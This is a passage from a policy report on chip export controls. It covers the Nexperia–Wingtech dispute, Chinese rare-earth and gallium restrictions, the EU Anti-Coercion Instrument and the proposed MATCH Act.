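Neither rule needed an ally's consent. Partners helped shape the September 2024 controls and could avoid the licence requirement by adopting the same controls themselves. The November rule offers the five countries no comparable exchange. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime. Two days before the rule took effect, Singapore's ministries were still studying the details and asking how their companies could keep "trusted access". Malaysia was waiting for an official explanation before notifying its 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

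BIS's policy for reviewing licences in the five countries is the best guide to what it wants. National Law Review (2026) reports that officials will consider American security interests, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates enforcement with BIS. Malaysia had already made some progress on export controls. In July 2026 it added requirements for exporting American AI chips or moving them through its territory, but BIS still put it on the list four months later. Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and their imports of controlled processors. A separate data-centre bill is due in parliament in 2027.

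Countries can also bargain for a better ranking. In February 2025, when Israel was trying to move out of the middle tier, Globes reported that Washington would probably demand Israeli rules against technology leaking to China, and might make the move part of a wider Middle East agreement. The UAE had more success, going from a cap in the AI Diffusion Rule to a July 2026 rule whose title includes the words "Enhanced Favorable Treatment". Its companies may have become more trustworthy in the 18 months between the two rules, but its money and its relations with the White House probably mattered too.

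BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in its export control system. On 1 December 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He nevertheless said Malaysia would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets.

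## The Nexperia dispute

In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, wherever they operate. This brought Nexperia, a Dutch maker of very simple chips, under restrictions meant for its Chinese parent. Within a week a Dutch minister, an Amsterdam court and the Chinese government had each intervened in the company, and by late October carmakers were running short of parts.

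Nexperia makes transistors and other basic components, such as those that switch a car's lights on and off. According to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025), it produces 110 billion chips a year and meets 40% of the European car industry's needs. Its 2024 revenue was $2.06 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026), so the average chip sold for less than two cents.

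### Wafers from Europe, chips from Dongguan

Vincent Karremans, then the Dutch economic affairs minister, described Nexperia's production chain in a letter to parliament dated 19 November 2025 (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). Factories in Europe, mainly in Germany and the United Kingdom, make the wafers. Nexperia then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them, so each half of the chain depends on the other.

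Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The head of the Chinese unit gave this figure in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. If the same share applies to the number of chips, the plant handled about 77 billion a year.

American and European controls restrict technology that China has trouble making for itself. China can package transistors without difficulty, so no allied control covered this step, and China could stop it at any time. Carmakers could not easily buy elsewhere because, as Tan (2026) notes in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, Nexperia's parts meet reliability standards that uncertified alternatives do not.

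### The American affiliates rule

Wingtech, a Chinese technology group, bought Nexperia in 2019. In December 2024 BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List over evidence that it had helped the Chinese government acquire sensitive American chip technology. The listing did not cover Nexperia, a separate company under Dutch law.

The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 removed that protection. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule extends the licence requirements to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS adds their stakes together, so if two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 20% of a German toolmaker, the rule covers the toolmaker even though neither owner controls it.

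The licence requirement clearly applied to Nexperia because Wingtech owned all of it. An American supplier now needed a licence even to send a spare part to Nexperia's factory in Hamburg.

The rule took effect at once, but the Dutch had known for months that a similar rule was coming. The Amsterdam court later quoted minutes of a 12 June meeting between American and Dutch officials, which appear in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The Americans objected that Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was still its chief executive. They thought it "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced".

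Nexperia's European managers had been working on a remedy since 2023, with the ministry's support. They wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing, but Zhang rejected these changes. The changes might have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company and escape the American restrictions, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025).

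### The minister's order

On 30 September, one day after the American rule, Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act. This 1952 law lets the government secure the supply of vital goods, and no minister had ever used it. Karremans had concluded that Zhang was moving patents, money and know-how to a foreign company he controlled, and that he planned to close or shrink the European sites afterwards.

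The order could last up to a year. Nexperia said in a statement that, while the order was in force, it could not relocate parts of the company or dismiss executives without the minister's permission. Ordinary production and exports had to continue. Many reports described the order as a seizure of the company, but Karremans insisted that the state was supervising Nexperia and had not taken control of it.

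The order had limited force. In a parliamentary debate on 4 December, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, Karremans conceded that he had no power to remove Zhang and that it would be hard to recover anything already moved to China. He relied mainly on the risk of criminal penalties to deter managers from helping Zhang.

### The court's measures

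The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which rules on how companies are run, had the power to remove a chief executive. Several Nexperia directors applied to it on 1 October, and it suspended Zhang a day later. Karremans said it had never acted faster in such a case. On 7 October it confirmed the suspension, gave a temporary director the deciding vote on the board, and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator.

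The judges had documents showing that Zhang had made Nexperia order $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although Nexperia needed only about a third of that amount. They found that this "bordered on recklessness". The supplier was in financial trouble at the time, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the court case as completely separate from the order. The two had different legal bases, and the court later said that the order had played no part in its reasoning. But the state joined the case and supported the directors' requests, as the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledged in a letter of 3 December. The American rule, the order and the suspension all came within four days, and the Dutch MP Pieter Grinwis pointed out that Beijing could easily have seen them as connected.

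### China's response and the shortage

On 4 October the Chinese government imposed an export control on Nexperia's sites in China. Formally it was a licence requirement, but at first it worked much like a ban. The Dutch public first learned of the dispute when the minister's order leaked on 12 October.

The Chinese unit then stopped taking instructions from the headquarters in Nijmegen. Headquarters accused the unit of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Later in October, headquarters stopped sending it wafers. This added a second cause to the shortage, and Beijing could remove only the first.

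Volkswagen and Volvo warned that factories might close. Honda suspended production at plants in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*. Karremans told parliament that production had stopped at some companies but did not name them.

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year, and China agreed to pause its restrictions on rare earths and allow exports of Nexperia's chips to resume. The BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry* reports that China then exempted chips for civilian uses without explaining which uses counted.

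Karremans suspended his order on 19 November as a gesture of goodwill, though Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or know-how between its sites. Bruegel dates the end of the Chinese ban to 9 November, but Karremans told parliament almost a month later that China had not withdrawn the measure and was instead granting licences under it.

Licences did not solve the wafer problem. Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption* reports that several carmakers got round it by buying wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipping them to the Chinese unit themselves. Tan dates this relief to January 2026.

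### Rival court orders in 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept its earlier measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, a Wingtech company, although their voting rights have been transferred.

In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in damages. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China.

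On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and Zhang to stop interfering in Nexperia's business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). They must also withdraw some of their claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China. The company warns in Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court orders may be liable there. An executive with business in both countries could be unable to obey both courts.

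The table shows where the main decisions stood in early December 2026.

| Authority | Decision | Position |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| Dutch minister | Order under the Goods Availability Act, 30 September 2025 | Suspended since 19 November 2025; its maximum term was one year |
| Enterprise Chamber | Suspension of Zhang and transfer of voting rights, October 2025 | In force, with extra measures since November 2026 |
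| Chinese government | Export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites, 4 October 2025 | Eased for civilian uses in November 2025 |
| Dongguan court | Freeze on Nexperia's Chinese stakes, August 2026 | In force until August 2029 |

Nexperia reported one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, mostly from losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries. Its revenue fell by only about 1%. The dispute has also hurt Wingtech, whose auditor could not verify 57% of the company's assets. Most of those assets are in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech can no longer access.

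### What the European Commission could do

None of these decisions belonged to the European Commission. Karremans informed his European partners only after issuing the order. In the December debate, Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt argued that the Netherlands would have been in a stronger position towards China if it had involved those partners first. Claire Martens-America, of the minister's own party, compared this to asking the neighbourhood chat group for permission while the house is on fire. She also worried that consulting more widely would have let the plan leak to China.

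During the shortage, the Commission supported the Dutch talks with Beijing and kept in close contact with the Dutch government. China's commerce ministry publicly encouraged the EU to press the Netherlands to back down. But the Commission had little to offer in a negotiation, because it could not withdraw a Dutch order, overrule Dutch judges or suspend an American rule. The United States could suspend its own rule, which China wanted.

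### American pressure or mismanagement

Tan argues that Washington acted alone and left an ally to face the retaliation. The affiliates rule exposed a Dutch company, the Dutch government intervened, and China retaliated against European industry while the allies had no joint response ready. He warns that governments will eventually stop cooperating if they keep suffering the consequences of American decisions they had no part in. He thinks the allies should have threatened joint controls on goods China needs, such as machine tools and aircraft components.

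Part of Tan's case depends on whether American pressure led to the Dutch order. Besides the June minutes, he cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might get an exemption if it removed Zhang. The European Council on Foreign Relations, in *When the chips are down*, also thinks American pressure was likely, given what had happened with ASML.

Karremans has always denied it. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs stated in his first letter to parliament, dated 14 October, that he had neither taken instructions from any country nor consulted one. He maintained that he was responding to what Zhang was doing to the company. The wafer orders support his account, and so does the court's similar view of Zhang, which it reached independently. However, his strongest evidence is secret. He told parliament that he had seen it and found it very convincing, but that publishing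 it could endanger sources.

The two accounts can be reconciled. In February 2026 the court found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy because he expected sanctions. Bruegel similarly argues that once the American rule covered Nexperia, Wingtech gained much less from keeping it in Europe. Washington may therefore have caused the mismanagement that Karremans acted against, without anyone telling him to act.

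Tan's point about who bore the consequences would then hold even if everything Karremans said is true, with one qualification. The affiliates rule covered subsidiaries of listed companies worldwide, but China's export control applied only to Nexperia, and China demanded that the Dutch government revoke its order. China was therefore retaliating against the Dutch decision, even if the American decision created the danger. Earlier warning from Washington would not have been enough either, because the Dutch government had known of the problem since June and still had no response ready when China blocked the chip exports.

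### Leverage from a two-cent chip

The dispute began with American efforts to keep sensitive chip technology from China, but China retaliated by withholding some of the simplest chips on the market. Simple chips worked well for this because a supplier that withholds a two-cent transistor loses only two cents in revenue, but a carmaker cannot finish a car without it. Control lists rank chips by technical performance, so they are a poor guide to which chips give a country this kind of leverage.

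Beijing got part of what it wanted. Karremans suspended his order, and Washington suspended its rule as part of the wider truce. Wingtech had also insisted that any deal reinstate Zhang, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025). He is still out because of a court ruling, which a minister cannot withdraw.

China may not be able to use the same leverage so effectively again. Nexperia is investing in its own plants and outside manufacturers to replace the Chinese packaging. The Chinese unit, meanwhile, has found other wafers. It claims it took less than 11 months to reach mass production on 12-inch wafers, which the Dutch side does not make, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. Karremans had wanted to preserve the mutual dependence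 between the two halves, which he thought made supplies safer for Europe, but both are now reducing it.

The American rule could soon return, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged its suspension by only two months. Nexperia would then presumably fall under it again, since the rule depends on ownership and the court transferred only the voting rights. A sale that took Wingtech's stake below 50% would solve that problem. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are already sounding out investors about a majority or minority stake. But Wingtech refuses to become a minority owner, and Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that an earlier ruling by a Dongguan court bars six defendants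 from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia.

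## Chinese supply restrictions and the defences against economic coercion

Nexperia is already replacing the Chinese plants that packaged its transistors, but mines and refineries take longer to replace. China produced 99% of the world's raw gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and chipmaking. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* puts China's share at about 69% of rare earth output and 85% of processing capacity.

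Since 2023 the Chinese government has restricted exports of all these materials. It imposed some of the restrictions in response to American chip controls and others over tariffs or Taiwan.

### Japan and rare earths in 2010

The best-known precedent involved rare earths rather than chips. On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, Japanese traders reported that rare earth shipments from China to Japan had stopped. At the time, China mined well over 90% of the world's supply.

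Japan released the captain on 24 September, but normal trade did not resume until about November. The Chinese government denied that it had imposed an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how much trade stopped. By mid-2011 several rare earths cost many times what they had in early 2010. The dispute explains only part of this increase, because China had already cut its export quotas for all buyers in July 2010.

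In 2014 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the quotas, and China abolished them the following year. It now relies on export licences, which it defends on national security grounds, where trade law gives governments much more freedom.

### The answer to chip controls

In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its licence rule for lithography machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. Gallium is used in chips for radio equipment and power supplies, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. The Chinese rule applied to every destination and China did not call it retaliation, but the timing and the choice of chip materials make a link likely. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reports that gallium prices rose sharply and buyers scrambled to find other suppliers. China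 later extended the licence requirement to antimony and some graphite products, according to ABC Color's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026).

The link was much clearer in December 2024. A day after BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment, China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. American buyers ran short, and some companies got their supplies through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). American chip controls have leaked in much the same way.

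In April 2025 China began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, this time in a dispute over President Trump's tariffs. The licences put Western factories and arms makers under immediate pressure and forced the White House to retreat on tariffs, according to ECFR's *Stable decoupling*.

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the American affiliates rule, China went further with six new notices. The most ambitious, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required Chinese permission to export certain goods made outside China, including components for chips and AI hardware. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* explains that the notice used two rules familiar from American law. One covered foreign products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the value, and the other covered those made with certain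 Chinese rare-earth technology.

The Chinese threshold for a $1,000 product was $1, compared with $250 under the general American rule for goods going to China. According to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, China's commerce ministry called such controls common international practice. The United States could hardly object in principle to controlling foreign goods because of what went into them, since its own rule did the same.

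### What is in force in December 2026

China suspended only the October notices in November 2025, as part of its truce with the United States. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* made clear when the suspension began. Many press reports give the impression that the suspension covers China's other rare-earth rules too. For example, a Reuters report of 9 November 2026, published as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, mentions the April and October rules together and then describes a pause in "the measures".

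China's ban on sales to the United States causes similar confusion because only one of its two clauses is suspended. The other clause, which covers American military users, still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*.

| Chinese measure | Applies to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023), later some graphite and antimony | All countries | In force |
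| Ban on dual-use exports to military users (December 2024) | United States | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (December 2024) | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | All countries | In force |
| Six notices, including the rule on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | All countries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
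| Ban on dual-use exports for military purposes, with lists of companies (2026) | Japan | In force |

The suspended measures could return quickly. The American suspension of the affiliates rule also ends on 10 January, and the two governments are still negotiating an extension of the truce. China's commerce ministry has complained that BIS's November rule on remote access to chips broke understandings between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures.

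Even the licensing rules that remain in force can have very different effects from month to month, because Chinese officials decide how many licences to grant. China's rare earth exports rose by 75% between September and October 2025, after falling for three months, although the April licensing rule stayed the same throughout.

### Pressure on Japan over Taiwan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that Chinese action against Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response if it threatened Japan's survival. China demanded that she retract the remark. According to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*, China then warned its citizens against visiting Japan and signalled a new ban on Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026, the article reports, it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any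 purpose that would strengthen Japan's armed forces.

The January ban did not specify which items it covered (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). In February and June, China added lists of companies and institutions. According to *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Anli Partners, 40 Japanese entities can no longer receive any Chinese dual-use items, and another 40 face strict checks. Foreign companies may not pass such items on to the first 40 either.

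In June 2026 Chinese customs recorded no shipments to Japan of gallium or the rare earths dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Japan bought 66% of its imported rare-earth metals from China in 2025, according to Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions*. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan could run out of yttrium within months and had asked the American government and companies to help persuade China to ease its restrictions.

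China's foreign ministry says the controls are meant to stop Japan's "remilitarization" and its attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. Lü Chao, a Chinese academic quoted by the state-owned Global Times, accuses Japan of confusing these military restrictions with China's general licence rules for rare earths. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* gives this view some support, as it found that the missing shipments were mainly of materials connected with the defence industry.

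But dysprosium and terbium are also used in electric car motors, so a month without shipments probably hurt civilian buyers too. The ban on anything that could strengthen Japan's armed forces has no obvious limit, much like the American military argument for chip controls.

The Standard's *China defends yttrium export controls on Japan, citing remilitarization concerns* treats the restrictions as a response to Takaichi's remarks. China's public demand was about Taiwan and did not mention Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment. The two issues could still affect each other, since a yttrium shortage would give the Japanese government a good reason to avoid a second dispute with China, over etching machines.

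So far the pressure has not achieved its stated aim. In January 2026 Takaichi said that Japan would not automatically fight if China and the United States clashed over Taiwan, but she has not retracted her original remark.

### How the EU defines coercion

The EU has had a law against economic coercion, usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, since December 2023. GMF's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* traces the idea to American steel tariffs and threats of sanctions during the first Trump administration. The immediate cause was China's response in 2021 after Lithuania moved closer to Taiwan. China restricted Lithuanian goods and pressured other companies that used Lithuanian parts.

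Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a non-EU country engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and thereby interferes in a legitimate sovereign choice. The act can be as minor as expressing a position, so a European minister's remark about Taiwan would count as one.

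The purpose of the measure is the hardest part to prove. China's gallium rule of 2023 came with no public demand and applied to all buyers, so the EU would have struggled to show that it was meant to coerce the Netherlands. The halt in Nexperia's exports would have been an easier case, because China openly demanded that a Dutch minister withdraw his order.

The EU must also consider how severe the measure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether the other country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised. China would probably cite its own national security as such a concern.

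### A Danish example

Suppose Denmark starts to require licences for a machine that inspects advanced chips. China stops selling germanium to Danish companies, and a Chinese official says that sales will resume when Denmark withdraws the rule. The case would go through these steps:

1. The Commission examines the Chinese measure, either at Denmark's request or on its own initiative. This should normally take no more than four months.
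2. If the Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this. A qualified majority must agree (15 governments with 65% of the EU's population). The Council should decide within eight weeks, or normally ten at the latest.
3. The Commission calls on China to stop and offers talks, which can include mediation or an international court. It normally has up to six months to assess whether the EU needs to retaliate.
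4. If the talks fail, the Commission chooses countermeasures and submits them to a committee of national representatives, which votes by the same majority. If there is no such majority for or against, the Commission can turn to an appeal committee, where only a qualified majority against the measures can stop them.
5. The countermeasures normally take effect within three months, which gives China a last chance to back down.

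If every stage took its full normal time, Denmark would wait about 15 months (4 + 2 + 6 + 3). The Commission can move faster, and it can skip the final warning when necessary to protect the EU's interests. But a Danish lens maker with three months' stock of germanium would probably have to stop production before the Council voted.

Denmark would also need a lot of support. Germany, Italy and Spain together have more than 40% of the EU's population, so they and any fourth country could block the decision in the second step by voting against Denmark or abstaining.

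The EU's possible countermeasures go well beyond tariffs. It can shut Chinese companies out of public contracts, restrict their investments or banking, and limit their patent protection. The response must be proportionate and not exceed the damage to the EU.

The list includes restrictions on goods already under export control. The Commission has no vote on ASML's licences, but it could propose stopping ASML's shipments to China in retaliation for coercion. Member states might contest this, because the Regulation leaves the division of powers between them and the EU unchanged.

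### Why the EU has never used it

The EU had still not used the instrument by November 2026, according to a Politico report cited by the Macedonian news site Denar. The European Parliament had asked for it in January, during a dispute with the United States over Greenland, but the Commission preferred to negotiate.

The most detailed explanation is *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a study by Lukas Schaupp and colleagues for GTPO, a European trade policy institute. The study covers 27 public cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest case directly affected seven members, far short of the 15 needed in the Council, and 12 members do not appear in the data. Governments therefore have to decide whether to risk Chinese retaliation over a problem that mostly affects other members. Anna Horn of the Swedish research institute SIEPS also notes in *Antitvångsinstrumentet*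 that using the EU's anti-coercion instrument could hurt some member states more than others.

On these numbers, the victims cannot win a vote on their own. They could still win with support from other countries, which might back a neighbour for the sake of EU unity or because they fear being next. Nobody knows how the governments would vote, since the Commission has never asked them.

Schaupp proposes letting the Commission alone decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control over retaliation. Schaupp argues that governments already worry about retaliation when they vote on a finding of coercion, even though the finding itself imposes no penalty on the other country. The Commission would also have to open an examination when published indicators are met, so it could not avoid a case for diplomatic reasons.

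In October 2026 France and Germany called for a faster tool that would let the Commission respond within days, according to Arab News' *EU trade chief seeks to dial down China tensions*. Under their proposal, the Commission's measures would go ahead unless a qualified majority of governments opposed them. In the Danish example, Germany, Italy and Spain could then no longer stop the response without the support of at least 12 other countries.

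The Commission plans to present its own version on 9 December. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said on 30 November that the instrument would let the EU restrict access to its market and would not single out any country, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) reports that China has already threatened to retaliate.

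The new tool might not help Denmark anyway. Portfolio's *Kemény lépéssel oldaná meg a Kína-problémát az EU* (2026) cites anonymous sources who describe three situations in which the Commission could use it:

- another country interferes in the EU's trade decisions;
- it breaks WTO rules or other agreements and refuses to settle the dispute;
- the EU economy faces a direct and serious threat.

A Danish licence rule is a national decision, and a shortage of germanium in one small country hardly threatens the whole EU economy. Much would depend on the final wording. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and lacks only the political will to use it.

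### Japan's law and stockpiles

Japan has concentrated on reducing the harm that coercion can do. Its Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022 subsidises companies that stockpile critical materials, develop substitutes or find new suppliers. The government has listed rare-earth magnets, critical minerals and chips as eligible goods. The Act also covers the security of infrastructure, support for new technology and secret patents, but as passed it gave the government no power to retaliate.

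Japan began reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths long before the Act. After 2010 it helped finance Lynas, an Australian rare-earth producer, and China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90% to roughly two thirds. This did not prevent the shortages of 2026, partly because China has much greater control over the supply of heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium.

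Stockpiles and other suppliers seem to have given Japan time. The warnings about yttrium came 18 months after China first required licences for it and nine months after the January ban. A government that can hold out for a year has much more room to negotiate than one whose factories close within weeks. The EU's instrument and Japan's law would therefore work better together, since the EU could use the extra months to complete its procedure.

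### Sharing the cost among allies

Allied governments could also defend one another. In 2022 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to it, proposed an "economic Article 5", named after NATO's mutual defence clause. Members would treat economic coercion of one as coercion of all. In May 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, took the much smaller step of setting up a platform to share information and coordinate responses. No member promised to retaliate or pay on another's behalf.

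*EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026) uses an economic model of world trade in which China restricts exports of high-tech equipment to the EU to force a political concession. The EU either gives in or imposes equal restrictions on its own high-tech exports, depending on how much lost income it will tolerate. China anticipates the EU's response and restricts exports only if it expects to win the concession with losses it will accept.

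When the EU responds alone, it loses more income than China at every level of restriction. When close trading partners join in, the losses are more even, and China can coerce the EU successfully in far fewer situations. But the partners gain slightly if they stay out and lose substantially if they take part, so Wolf concludes that the EU would have to offer them something in return. The model also predicts that tariffs on simple Chinese manufactures would deter China more than an equal restriction on European high-tech exports.

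The results are only a rough guide to a mineral dispute. In the model, restrictions raise prices and trade shrinks gradually, whereas a country that supplies 99% of raw gallium can shut down a factory. The group of partners also excludes the United States, the ally whose help would probably matter most.

### Would anyone believe the promise?

A promise to share costs is cheap if China believes it, because China then has less reason to restrict supplies. But each ally may be tempted to back out when it has to pay. In the Danish example, using invented figures, losing germanium costs Denmark €1,000 million, and its licence rule is worth €300 million to it. Alone, Denmark drops the rule. If ten governments split the cost equally, Denmark pays €100 million and keeps the rule.

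Each of the other nine governments must also pay €100 million. In return, if China ever does the same to one of them, that government will pay €100 million instead of giving up a rule worth €300 million, which saves it €200 million. A government that cares only about money and never has to pay for anyone but Denmark would join only if it thought its own chance of being targeted was above one in two. Most governments would probably put the risk lower, especially the 12 EU members missing from Schaupp's data.

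A fund that governments have paid into beforehand is more credible than a promise to retaliate, because they don't have to find the courage or the money after China has acted. The European Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism for member states that face coercion. But the mechanism would need money while member states are still arguing over the EU's next long-term budget, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026).

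Allies could also share minerals, but China's rules on Japan restrict this. A German company that sent Chinese gallium to one of the 40 barred Japanese entities would break Chinese law and might lose its own supply. The EU could not use its Anti-Coercion Instrument on Japan's behalf, because its definition of coercion covers only pressure on the EU or its members. The Regulation allows the Commission to coordinate with other countries facing similar coercion, so a joint response is possible if China puts pressure on the EU and Japan at the same time.

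China has less reason to doubt that its threats work after seeing the White House retreat in 2025. The Berlin think tank GPPi judges that Beijing currently thinks it has little to lose in Europe, although access to the European market would give the EU real leverage if the EU were willing to use it. ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* warns Europeans against relying on Washington to negotiate for them, because an American deal with China might leave them out.

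Japan's experience supports the warning. When China extended its truce with the United States in November 2026, it kept the October 2025 rules on hold for every country, so Japan benefited too. But the restrictions aimed at Japan stayed in force, even though Japan had asked the United States for help the month before. Either the United States did not make their removal a condition of the truce, or it tried to and China refused.

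## The MATCH Act and the European response

Allied governments also face pressure from Washington. A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chipmaking equipment a deadline to adopt controls equal to American ones. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act.

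### From April to December 2026

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on 2 April with ten cosponsors, five from each party (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved a narrower text at the committee stage, which BillTrack50's *HR8170* (2026) dates to 22 April. In June Baumgartner redrafted the MATCH Act as an amendment to the defence bill.

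In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and two related chip bills, while three conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep all three. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that Scott had given it the day before.

Both chambers must still pass the defence act and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. When President Trump vetoed that year's act in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days. Leaders expected to publish the final text within days of Scott's approval. Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal, apart from a softer rule on servicing, so the earlier House and Senate texts are a reasonable guide to the rest.

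### Which machines and which factories

The bill combines two controls. The countrywide control covers certain machines going anywhere in China, and the factory control covers nearly any equipment or part that certain factories might buy.

The countrywide control in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers all immersion DUV machines, including the oldest ones, which are on neither the Dutch nor the EU list. It also covers tools for etching at very low temperatures, for depositing cobalt, and for making the vertical connections in stacked memory chips. The only general exception is for existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

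American officials would add other equipment to the list if China could not yet make a good substitute in quantity. Under the Senate bill, a substitute would count only if Chinese toolmakers could meet 75% of demand from China and the other target countries, and chipmakers elsewhere were as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's. If those countries wanted 200 etching machines a year, China would need to be able to make 150 that a factory in Taiwan or Germany would willingly buy. Immersion lithography equipment would stay on the list even if China met this test.

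The factory control covers Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips. It also covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, so a German company could no longer sell lenses to a Chinese rival of ASML. The 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan had no specific control of this kind.

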